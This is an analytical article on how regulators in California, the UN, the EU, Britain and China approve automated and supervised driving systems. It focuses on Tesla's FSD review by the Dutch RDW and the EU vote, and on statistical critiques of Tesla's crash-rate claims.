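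California treats the miles only as a condition for applying, not as proof of safety, so the objection is not decisive. The applicant must also describe its safety case, which has to cover hardware failures, mistakes by working systems, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. The company also reports its test miles, crashes and hard-braking events. For driverless cars, it reports every time one got stuck in the past year, and for conditional automation, every relevant system failure. The DMV must then be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define numerically.

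A company has to apply again before it adds a new area, road type or vehicle model, or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. It must normally complete another 25,000 test miles for each change. The omission of new software from these changes is a notable gap, because an update can make old evidence less relevant without changing where the car drives. But requiring a new application for every update could delay the safety updates that the rules require companies to make.

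For cars sold to the public, the maker must also teach owners what the system can and can't do, and prevent it from driving until the owner has installed any available updates that the rules require. A car without manual controls must either comply fully with federal rules or have an exemption, so the unresolved question about the Cybercab matters in California too. Taxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV's new regulations don't change the commission's rules.

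Permission remains conditional after it is granted. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The DMV can reduce the size of a fleet, bar it from certain roads or weather, or require a human in the car again. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

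### United Nations and European rules

Most countries outside North America use some form of type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before it goes on sale. Many belong to a 1958 UN agreement under which countries that apply the same regulation accept each other's approvals under it. UN Regulation 157, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2020, was the first such regulation for conditional automation. It originally allowed a car to keep its lane at up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

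Under Regulation 157, the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex defines "preventable" fairly exactly with a model of a careful human driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, close to a full emergency stop on a dry road.

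If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car moves into its lane at 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by about 6.4 metres while the model driver reacts, and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. If the gap was more than about 10 metres when the danger became apparent, the model driver would avoid a crash, so the system must avoid it too. If the gap was much smaller, the crash might count as unpreventable.

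The regulation also requires that, after prompting the driver to take over, the system normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. The approval authority examines the maker's safety processes and documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads, but it doesn't require a set total of miles.

The European Union has a separate rule for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It covers shuttles and taxis in defined areas, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated parking. The 2022 text allows only small series, which for cars means 1,500 of each type a year, and lets member states decide where the vehicles may operate. In March 2025 the European Commission announced plans to relax the limit on numbers, starting with parking systems.

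This regulation comes closest to setting an official safety target. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though a maker may use another measure if it can justify it. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate in the RAND report. Demonstrating that rate from driving data alone would take about 750 million miles without a death. A full year's series of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years to cover that distance. The authorities evidently expect makers to prove safety mostly through analysis and simulation.

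A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving, including cars without any driver. A UN working party agreed on the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the vehicle forum for a vote in June. The draft would require an audit of the company's safety management, a safety case, physical tests and reporting after release. A companion text would serve countries that use self-certification, such as the United States. UN regulations take effect at least six months after member countries are formally notified, so makers could not expect approvals under this one before 2027.

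### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Transport Secretary to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The Transport Secretary authorises each vehicle, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives.

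This is a stricter standard than Musk's "average human driver", since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because no reliable crash rate exists for careful drivers. An authority can still judge a particular crash by whether a careful driver would have avoided it, which is the test in Regulation 157. A car with an excellent average safety record could therefore still fall short by doing something no careful person would do.

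The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought the planned start of small taxi-like and bus-like pilots forward to spring 2026. A pilot that resembles a taxi service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. A company that wanted to sell driverless cars to the British public in 2024 would have had to wait for the authorisation system to be set up, however good its software was.

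China started with a pilot programme in November 2023, when four ministries invited carmakers to apply together with the companies that would operate the cars and the cities where they would drive. The first two product permits for conditional automation followed in December 2025. One covered a Changan saloon, which could drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing. The other covered an Arcfox saloon at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Designated companies ran both, and the permits did not let private buyers use the feature. Driverless taxis have developed separately, mostly under permits from individual cities.

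### Where the waiting came from

Waymo's permits in California are the fairest test of whether regulators delay safe cars, because there is now strong evidence that its cars crash less than human drivers on city streets. The DMV allowed Waymo to test without a driver in October 2018. Waymo only began driverless rides for its own employees in San Francisco in March 2022, so it spent most of those years preparing the cars. From August 2023, after a vote by the Public Utilities Commission, it could charge the public for driverless rides throughout the city. Regulators could therefore have delayed Waymo by at most about 17 months, during which it was still expanding and improving the service.

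The mileage requirement explains almost none of that delay. Waymo now drives 50,000 miles in about two hours. A test fleet of 20 cars, each covering 250 miles a day, could drive that distance and finish a stage in ten days. Waymo had opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Arizona required no comparable permit, but the wide streets of suburban Phoenix were also easier to drive on than San Francisco's.

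Waymo's cars have proved less ready for freeways. On 5 November 2026 three of them entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers driverless testing as well as public service.

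Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. It continues to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, and Waymo called the episodes largely isolated. But it had already paused freeway service in May because of the same weakness, and its recall report in June described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. A flaw in the technology caused this delay. Waymo's published crash rates leave out freeways, so they couldn't have shown whether its cars were safe there.

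Tesla holds a California permit to test with a safety driver, but it reported no autonomous test miles to the state for 2020 through 2025. Its Bay Area taxis run FSD (Supervised), which makes the person in the driver's seat the driver, so those miles don't count towards a driverless permit. The service covered more than a million miles in about its first three months. At that pace, Tesla could have completed 50,000 qualifying miles in under a week.

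Tesla hasn't applied in California, so the state can't be delaying its application. Lambert's explanation, that Tesla is unwilling to hand over the data, fits the company's habit of treating safety information as confidential. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the data would also show that the system isn't ready. Tesla's driverless service in Texas is some evidence that the system is ready for parts of some cities, but California would ask for more than that.

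The Audi A8 is one clear case of rules delaying conditional automation. In 2017 Audi presented the saloon, which was designed to drive itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but authorities had no international rule under which to approve the feature. The wait took up much of the model's time on the market, and Audi abandoned the feature in spring 2020, shortly before the UN adopted Regulation 157.

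After that, regulators approved systems fairly quickly, but customers were slow to adopt them. Honda won Japanese approval for a traffic jam system in November 2020 and leased out 100 cars equipped with it. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for Drive Pilot in December 2021, and BMW introduced a similar feature in 2024. UN rules have allowed such systems to operate at up to 130 km/h since 2023, but the fastest version of Drive Pilot reached only 95 km/h. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, the owner of Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its own system because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand.

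The difficulty of certifying Drive Pilot state by state in America helped turn Mercedes-Benz towards supervised driving. Keeping a car safe while its driver reads also takes expensive hardware, which the car would need even if the approval process changed. Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain motorways at limited speeds, so it would probably have sold poorly under any rules.

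### Whether approval is too slow

The case that approval is too slow is strongest for federal equipment rules. Standards written for human drivers have required companies to justify leaving out mirrors that nobody would use. The exemption process has been slow by the regulator's own account. In a 2025 letter quoted by TTNews, NHTSA promised most decisions "within months rather than years". During the wait, the public loses whatever safety benefit the vehicle would have brought, and officials learn little about how well it drives, because the review concerns missing equipment, such as a pedal, that has no bearing on its driving. Small companies may also run out of money before they get an answer.

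The case against state permits is weaker. The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress in May 2026, would stop states from restricting automated driving systems whose makers had developed a safety case, according to Sidley. A single national rule would spare companies from satisfying many states. But unless the federal government reviewed the safety case before release, the bill would remove the only American check of that kind. Some people want California to be stricter. Days before the DMV issued the first permits to test driverless lorries, the Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, sued to have the new rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

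Approval in advance catches only some problems. The August 2023 vote that allowed Waymo to expand in San Francisco gave Cruise the same permission. Eleven weeks later, after a Cruise taxi had dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV also permitted Waymo's freeway service and later restricted it. In both cases, the state's power to demand information and withdraw permission mattered more than the original decision.

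That power works best when a regulator can restrict the part of a service that has gone wrong and leave the rest running. Waymo's taxis still serve California's surface streets, where the evidence for their safety is good. The company must show that its cars reliably recognise construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the freeways. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

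## How supervised systems are approved and Europe's review of Tesla's software

In 2016 Musk treated approval as an obstacle to full self-driving. Partial autonomy could go on sale immediately, and in the United States it did, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and no regulator has to approve a supervised system before sale. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval first. Tesla dates FSD (Supervised) to 2020, but European customers did not get it until April 2026, and by early December only 12 of the 27 EU countries allowed it.

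### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains Europe's main rules for partial automation, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". It took effect in September 2024. Its drafters wanted to permit features that older steering rules had excluded, but they also saw a danger that the better a system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less carefully they are likely to supervise it. They acknowledged that driver monitoring can check hands and eyes but cannot directly detect a wandering mind.

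The regulation therefore sets time limits for warnings at speeds above 10 km/h. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must warn the driver to hold it again within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away, the first warning must come within 5 seconds and a stronger one within another 3. The car must start to stop itself no more than 10 seconds after that. If this happens more than once, the driver cannot use the system again until the next trip. Under these limits, a driver could look away for up to 18 seconds before the car began to stop, during which it would cover 650 metres at 130 km/h. Makers may set the warnings to come sooner.

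A driver can command a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, or confirm one that the system proposes. The system can also start one itself after giving notice, but the 2024 text left blank most of the detailed rules for this. No manoeuvre may begin while the car is warning the driver to pay attention. Sideways acceleration in a bend may not normally exceed 3 m/s², which a car reaches at 50 km/h on a curve with a radius of about 64 metres.

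The driver may choose a speed above the limit, and the car must then show a warning. But the system must not offer a standing setting for exceeding every limit by some margin.

These rules have since become looser. A first series of amendments allowed systems to start manoeuvres themselves and to drive without asking the driver to put their hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). According to the United Nations (2025), amendments to the regulation became binding that September. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW soon became the first carmaker in Germany, and possibly the world, to win approval for hands-off driving under Regulation 171.

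In June 2026, a UN committee adopted a second series along with the regulation for cars that drive themselves (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, wrote in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the draft lets cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on everywhere else. GlobalAutoRegs recorded an objection from Norway's representative during the negotiations that such systems might come too close to automated driving. Tesla wants to go further, with hands-off driving in cities.

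### The exemption route

Because its system did not fit Regulation 171, Tesla applied under Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which lets a maker seek approval for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The maker must explain the conflict and prove with test results that its product is at least as safe as the rules require. Ford had already used this route for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways.

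The legal test in Article 39 compares the new system with one that follows the rule, whereas Musk compared partial autonomy with a person driving alone. A car that exceeds the speed limit might crash less often than a human driver but more often than it would if it kept to the limit, in which case it would pass Musk's test but fail the legal one.

A national authority can grant a provisional approval for its own country, and other countries may accept it. An EU-wide approval needs authorisation from the European Commission after a committee of member states votes. The Commission can attach restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles, but the approval must last at least 36 months.

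If the Commission refuses, the national authority must revoke the provisional approval six months later. Cars built under it before then may still enter service in countries that accepted it. If the Commission agrees, it must propose changes to the UN regulation that made the exemption necessary. A vote for Tesla's exemption would therefore be a step towards looser rules for every carmaker.

### What Tesla asks for

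Tesla has requested five exemptions from the first amended version of the 2024 rules. The table compares them with the original version, which is less flexible about keeping hands on the wheel and about manoeuvres the system starts itself.

| Tesla's request | Rule in the 2024 text |
| --- | --- |
| On motorways, start manoeuvres itself and omit hands-on requests, if the car can monitor the driver visually | Hands-on request within 5 to 10 seconds; detailed rules for such manoeuvres left blank |
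| Do the same on all other roads | The same |
| Start manoeuvres whatever the driver's detected state, even during a warning | No manoeuvre while the driver is disengaged or receiving a warning |
| Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | Normally 3 m/s² |
| Drive faster than the detected speed limit to suit surrounding traffic | No standing margin above the limit |

Tesla attributes the conflict to how its software works. Its neural network learns to imitate good human driving and chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla calls incompatible with rule-based, deterministic regulation. Tesla also says the limits sometimes prevent safe and intuitive actions and make the system less comfortable, so fewer people will use it.

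The technical part of this argument is weaker than it sounds. Engineers can put a fixed limit around a learned system, for example by capping the speed the network may request, as Tesla offered to do in its talks with Germany. A cap might make the car drive less smoothly, and a network trained on human driving will sometimes request speeds above the legal limit because people speed, but neither problem makes compliance impossible. The first three requests also depend heavily on what the driver must do, which Tesla can change without retraining the network. The point about comfort is stronger, since a system that owners switch off cannot protect them, but it helps Tesla's case only if the system makes driving safer.

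The third request is perhaps the hardest to accept. It has some merit when a lane is ending, because a car that waits for the driver to look up may reach the end of the lane first. Tesla's evidence is that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America began within 7 seconds after a driver monitoring warning. But that is still about 13 million lane changes that began just after the car detected a problem with the driver's attention.

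Tesla also reports that drivers in its European test cars made at least one relevant check before more than 90% of lane changes. Those drivers were Tesla engineering staff, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check.

For the speed exemption, Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the car was exceeding the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This is good evidence that the car doesn't speed past other traffic, but it doesn't show that speeding with the traffic is as safe as keeping to the limit, as Article 39 requires Tesla to prove.

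### The Dutch approval

Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, and the two began a joint testing programme about 18 months before the decision. Tesla repeatedly announced when it expected approval. RDW eventually responded publicly, confirming that the review was in its final phase but not that approval was certain. RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, written after the Dutch transport minister faced questions in parliament in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself. The tests took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data, which included 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. It has since required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

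RDW's claims about safety have become more modest. In its first explanation, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said "at least as safe". Both times it credited continuous, strict monitoring of the driver. The approved system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel if they keep watching the road and can take over at once. Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention are temporarily blocked from using it.

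The European test miles cannot establish much about crashes. Tesla reports 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision caused by the system's performance. By RAND's formula for failure-free driving, this record shows only that such collisions happen less than once in about 265,000 miles, with 95% confidence. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one major collision per 660,000 miles. The test drivers were also professionals, ready to prevent the system's mistakes.

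Tesla has far more data from North America than from Europe, but RDW warns that the American and European versions are not comparable. If RDW is right, Tesla's billions of American miles are at most weak evidence for the European version, and the case for that version has to rely on the smaller European sample and RDW's own tests.

Customers have since added to that sample. RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but RDW does not define the phrase. At Tesla's own American rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, there would be about three on average over that distance, and the chance of none would be about 6%. Dutch roads may be safer than American ones, or RDW may be leaving out crashes it does not blame on the system.

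### Pressure on the regulator

An October 2026 Reuters investigation, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), described hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven European countries. Tesla repeatedly asked the Dutch regulator, RDW, to make its examination less intensive and tried, with some success, to set the terms and methods of the tests. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) adds that the company balked at a €365,000 bill.

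RDW staff often answered in a conciliatory tone, writing of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and had concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently, and that contact with them is routine.

Some of this contact is unavoidable because Article 39 requires the applicant to supply test results, and the emails do not show that RDW reached the wrong conclusion. They still matter because regulators in other countries are relying heavily on the Dutch work, so any weakness in it could affect decisions across Europe.

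Outsiders cannot easily check the regulators' work. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that regulators withheld the safety data after pressure from the company. RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

Seven traffic safety researchers examined the European study that Tesla sent to regulators, and all found that it gave no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. The sample was too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted other events, such as hard braking, honking and use of the indicators. The researchers considered hard braking a better proxy for danger than honking, but the link between hard braking and crash rates is not well established. They also objected to comparing Tesla's professional drivers with ordinary owners.

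### From one country to twelve

Lithuania was the first country to accept the Dutch approval, and Estonia followed, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). By early October, Belgium, Denmark, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Croatia had also authorised the software. In November, Italy became the first large EU country to authorise it, without waiting for the EU vote, while France still refuses (Loupia, *L'Italie autorise le FSD de Tesla avant le vote européen*, 2026).

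Nordic officials had been more doubtful in the spring. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) described emails in which officials questioned the technology and its claimed safety benefits. Electrek's *Tesla 'FSD' faces EU regulator skepticism over speeding, safety concerns* lists speeding, icy roads and driver distraction among the worries in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway. Denmark has since approved the system, but Sweden still has concerns about speeding, as does France.

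At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring reports for countries that adopt its approval. According to ETSC, RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine crashes involving the system and publish their findings, as they do in aviation, because one software fault can affect thousands of cars.

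ETSC opposes the approval more generally. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it told the Dutch authority that Tesla's functions appear to go beyond what even the second series of amendments to Regulation 171 allows. A letter to ministers adds that no public evidence shows a benefit over the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires.

Germany has not accepted the Dutch approval, but it now supports an EU-wide one. Its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September, and they agreed that the car may drive up to 10% above the speed limit. Tesla also offered to replace the name Full Self-Driving, which the ministry considers misleading, with Tesla Assisted Driving (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). According to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, the ministry allowed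 the speed margin on the grounds that driving slightly too fast can sometimes smooth the flow of traffic.

A 10% margin allows 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, which makes the braking distance about 21% longer. That is a small margin compared with the American version, whose "Mad Max" mode can drive far over the limit. But it works only if the car reads the limit correctly. A Belgian safety group found in September that the system often misreads speed limits, according to a headline in Claims Journal. If it read 70 km/h where the limit was 50, a 10% margin would allow 77 km/h.

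### The vote on 15 December

RDW presented its case in May to the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which the member states vote. Approval needs at least 15 countries with more than 65% of the EU's population, according to Matta in *Tesla FSD*. Twelve countries allow the system, three short of the required number, but most are small. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so if both opposed the approval, they would need little help to block it. Germany's change of position therefore matters much more than one extra vote.

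As of 5 December, the committee has discussed the application at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. The agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time (Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also describes a vote on 15 December only as possible.

The Netherlands submitted a list of adjustments on 10 November, but Matta reports that a Commission letter of 27 November still called for changes to resolve safety concerns. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, describes these changes as necessary before the EU can approve the system. The Commission has not made the details public. Musk told shareholders in early December that he hoped for approval that month, but conditional approval or another delay seems at least as likely as unconditional approval.

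### China

Tesla has also needed clearance in China, where it has offered FSD (Supervised) on a limited basis since earlier this year, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026). In November 2025, Musk hoped for approval in February or March 2026. In May, Tesla began using the name Tesla Assisted Driving on its Chinese website and promised more functions later, but Matta found that it still had no firm date for a full launch. Musk now hopes for a decision in December, and EconoTimes could not establish what approval would add to the existing service.

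As in Europe, Tesla cannot simply release its American software to every owner in China. The Chinese process is harder to assess from outside because neither Musk nor the regulators have explained what remains unresolved. China's permits for conditional automation offer little guidance, since they cover systems that drive without constant supervision, and only in named cities. The delay also matters commercially because Tesla's retail sales in China fell by 15% in the first ten months of 2026, while it faced growing pressure from Xiaomi and Huawei.

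### How much of the delay is about the driver

The gap Musk described between working software and permission to use it now affects supervised driving too. Regulators are only partly responsible. Regulation 171 took effect only in 2024, but Tesla could in principle have applied sooner under Article 39, which is older. The joint tests in the Netherlands then took about 18 months, and the EU decision has taken almost eight more months so far. Whether the wait has caused or prevented deaths depends on how safe the system is when ordinary owners supervise it.

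Regulators have questioned the software, particularly its speed and its behaviour on ice. But RDW's case for approval depends on driver monitoring, and much of what Tesla wants to change concerns drivers' hands and eyes and the warnings they receive. Better software would not settle the questions about driver supervision, because drivers may supervise a better system less carefully. More miles with professional test drivers would not settle them either, because those drivers know the system and are paid to watch it.

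That is a good reason to start with a provisional approval in one country, monthly reports and the power to withdraw permission. The arrangement lets a regulator see how ordinary drivers behave before the whole EU commits. It would work better if RDW published the monthly reports. For the first 24 million kilometres, RDW told the public only the distance driven, the number of cars and that nothing relevant had happened.

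## Whether partial automation is already safer than human driving

Musk's fourth premise was that partial autonomy, used correctly, was "already significantly safer" than a person driving without it. Even after ten years and billions of miles, this is hard to check, because Tesla publishes crash rates without the records behind them and drivers choose when to switch the system on.

### The first death

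When Tesla disclosed the first known Autopilot death in June 2016, it said its customers had driven just over 130 million miles with the system on. Compared with the US average Musk cited of one death per 89 million miles, this makes Autopilot look about a third safer.

However, if deaths occur independently, one observed death gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 expected deaths over the same distance. Autopilot's true death rate could therefore have been as high as one per 23 million miles, nearly four times the national average, or as low as one per 5 billion, less than a fiftieth of the average. If Autopilot had been as dangerous as average driving, there would still have been a 57% chance of at most one death over that distance.

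More miles would have narrowed this range but would not have made the comparison fair. Drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways, which have few junctions and almost no pedestrians, and they used it in large, new, expensive cars. Someone driving a new Tesla without Autopilot on the same highways would also have been safer than average.

### The regulator's 40% figure

In January 2017 Tesla gained what looked like much better evidence, from NHTSA's report closing its investigation of the fatal crash without seeking a recall. The report compared how often airbags had inflated in Teslas before and after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The rate had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, and Tesla later cited this as a government finding.

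To check the figure, a small research company called Quality Control Systems requested the data under freedom of information law and sued to get them. It published *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* in February 2019. For most of the roughly 44,000 cars, NHTSA had incomplete records of the miles driven before or after Autosteer was installed. Counting the crashes before installation but leaving out some of the miles inflates the earlier crash rate, which makes the later rate look like an improvement.

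Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage records. In those cars, the rate of airbag crashes rose by 59% after Autosteer arrived.

The 59% figure comes from about a hundred crashes in an unrepresentative minority of the cars, and the data don't show whether Autosteer was on in any of them, so it doesn't show that Autosteer was dangerous. NHTSA had said in 2018 that its comparison was cursory and did not assess how well Autosteer worked. The episode left Tesla without government evidence for Musk's premise and showed how much a crash rate can depend on mileage records that outsiders can't see.

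### Tesla's current claims

Tesla's figure has changed several times since. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, described a car using FSD (Supervised) as ten times safer. In November Musk showed shareholders a chart that read "85% less crashes", or about one-seventh as many. According to Reuters (2026), Tesla had by then stopped including Autopilot, which is used on highways, where driving is relatively easy.

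Tesla separately claimed a ninefold safety advantage for Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, down from tenfold earlier that year, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* noted. By November 2026, Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions with FSD (Supervised), according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the company.

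The figures Tesla released in February 2026 are more useful because they include counts and distances. Those in the table come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys.

| Group | Major collisions | Miles driven | Miles per major collision | Advantage of FSD (Supervised) |
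| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FSD (Supervised), US and Canada | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | Over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 2.4-fold |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 6.2-fold |
| Tesla's estimate for all US drivers | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 8-fold |

The eightfold advantage combines the effect of the software with the effect of being in a fairly new Tesla. Measuring what the software adds requires a comparison with Teslas that people drive themselves, with automatic emergency braking and similar features working. That comparison reduces the advantage to 2.4-fold.

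Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, made the same correction to Tesla's November 2025 highway figures, and the advantage fell from 5.9-fold to 1.8-fold. He also pointed out that the Teslas without active safety features are cars from before 2014, rather than new cars with the features turned off. The sixfold difference in the table is therefore largely between new cars and old ones.

### How Tesla estimates the American average

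No federal agency counts major collisions as Tesla defines them. For the American average, Tesla uses a government sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and counts every vehicle involved. If a car needs towing because of a broken wheel but no airbag inflates, the crash counts in the American average but would not count against FSD (Supervised).

Tesla defends the choice by noting that, among the alternatives, one federal database consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property and another covers only deaths. Tesla also acknowledges that its assumptions may make the American average too high or too low. For example, many crashes are never reported to the police, but a Tesla can record its own automatically, which works against Tesla in this comparison.

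Reuters found that Tesla could have made a better comparison, because the federal data it used also include airbag deployments. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag-deployment crashes on both sides of the comparison. Tesla's tenfold advantage, which then covered Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) together, fell to about threefold. Two other researchers checked his calculation. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

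If a similar correction applies to the February figures, the average American vehicle has an airbag crash about every 2 million miles, roughly the same rate as Teslas driven manually with active safety features. This would be surprising, since the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old and the average Tesla is 4.1, and newer cars have better safety equipment. Perhaps the two sets of airbag records still count different things. Either way, it seems unwise to rely much on comparisons between Tesla's own records and national data.

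Some of the American figures are estimates. Federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, and they don't include minor collisions as Tesla defines them, so Tesla fills both gaps with ratios from its own manually driven cars. Its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions than the average driver therefore relies on an estimate of the average driver's minor collisions.

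Koopman also noticed that Tesla presents its oldest cars as representative of the average American vehicle, even though away from highways they went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with the 505,000 Tesla gives for that average.

Tesla has also claimed that FSD (Supervised) could save more than 32,000 American lives a year. Some researchers told Reuters that the estimate was meaningless. It assumes that Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

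### Comparing Teslas with Teslas on similar roads

Comparisons within Tesla's own fleet avoid these mismatches. They also weaken one of Koopman's objections, that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. He knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it never received data. This missing data hides some of the worst crashes, but it should affect manual driving and FSD (Supervised) about equally.

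The two groups still drive on different mixes of roads. In Tesla's European submission, highways account for 63% of the miles driven with FSD (Supervised) but only 46% of the miles driven manually. The submission gives crash rates for each class of road, covering North America from January to October 2025. The FSD (Supervised) figures include only cars with the HW4 computer.

| Road class | Major collisions with FSD (Supervised) | Rate per million miles | Rate for manual driving with active safety | Incidence rate ratio (95% range) |
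| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

A ratio of 0.55 means 45% fewer major collisions per mile. Altogether, cars using FSD (Supervised) had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, and manually driven cars had 2.5 times as many per mile. At the manual rate for each class of road, the same miles would have produced about 750 major collisions, so accounting for road class reduces the difference to about twofold.

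Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, made a similar adjustment to Tesla's older claims for Autopilot. According to *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), he corrected for the share of driving on freeways and concluded that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

Koopman complained in 2025 that Tesla's definition of a highway was unclear. The definition matters because, in one set of Pennsylvania data, state highways without limited access had 6.5 times the death rate of the Pennsylvania Turnpike. The European submission partly addresses his complaint by defining highways as limited-access roads, typically with a median and closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

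### Which miles, cars and drivers

Halving major collisions on similar roads would be a large benefit if the software caused it. Tesla told European regulators that it could not control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting or the difficulty of the situation. It asked them to read the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". On its American website, however, it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

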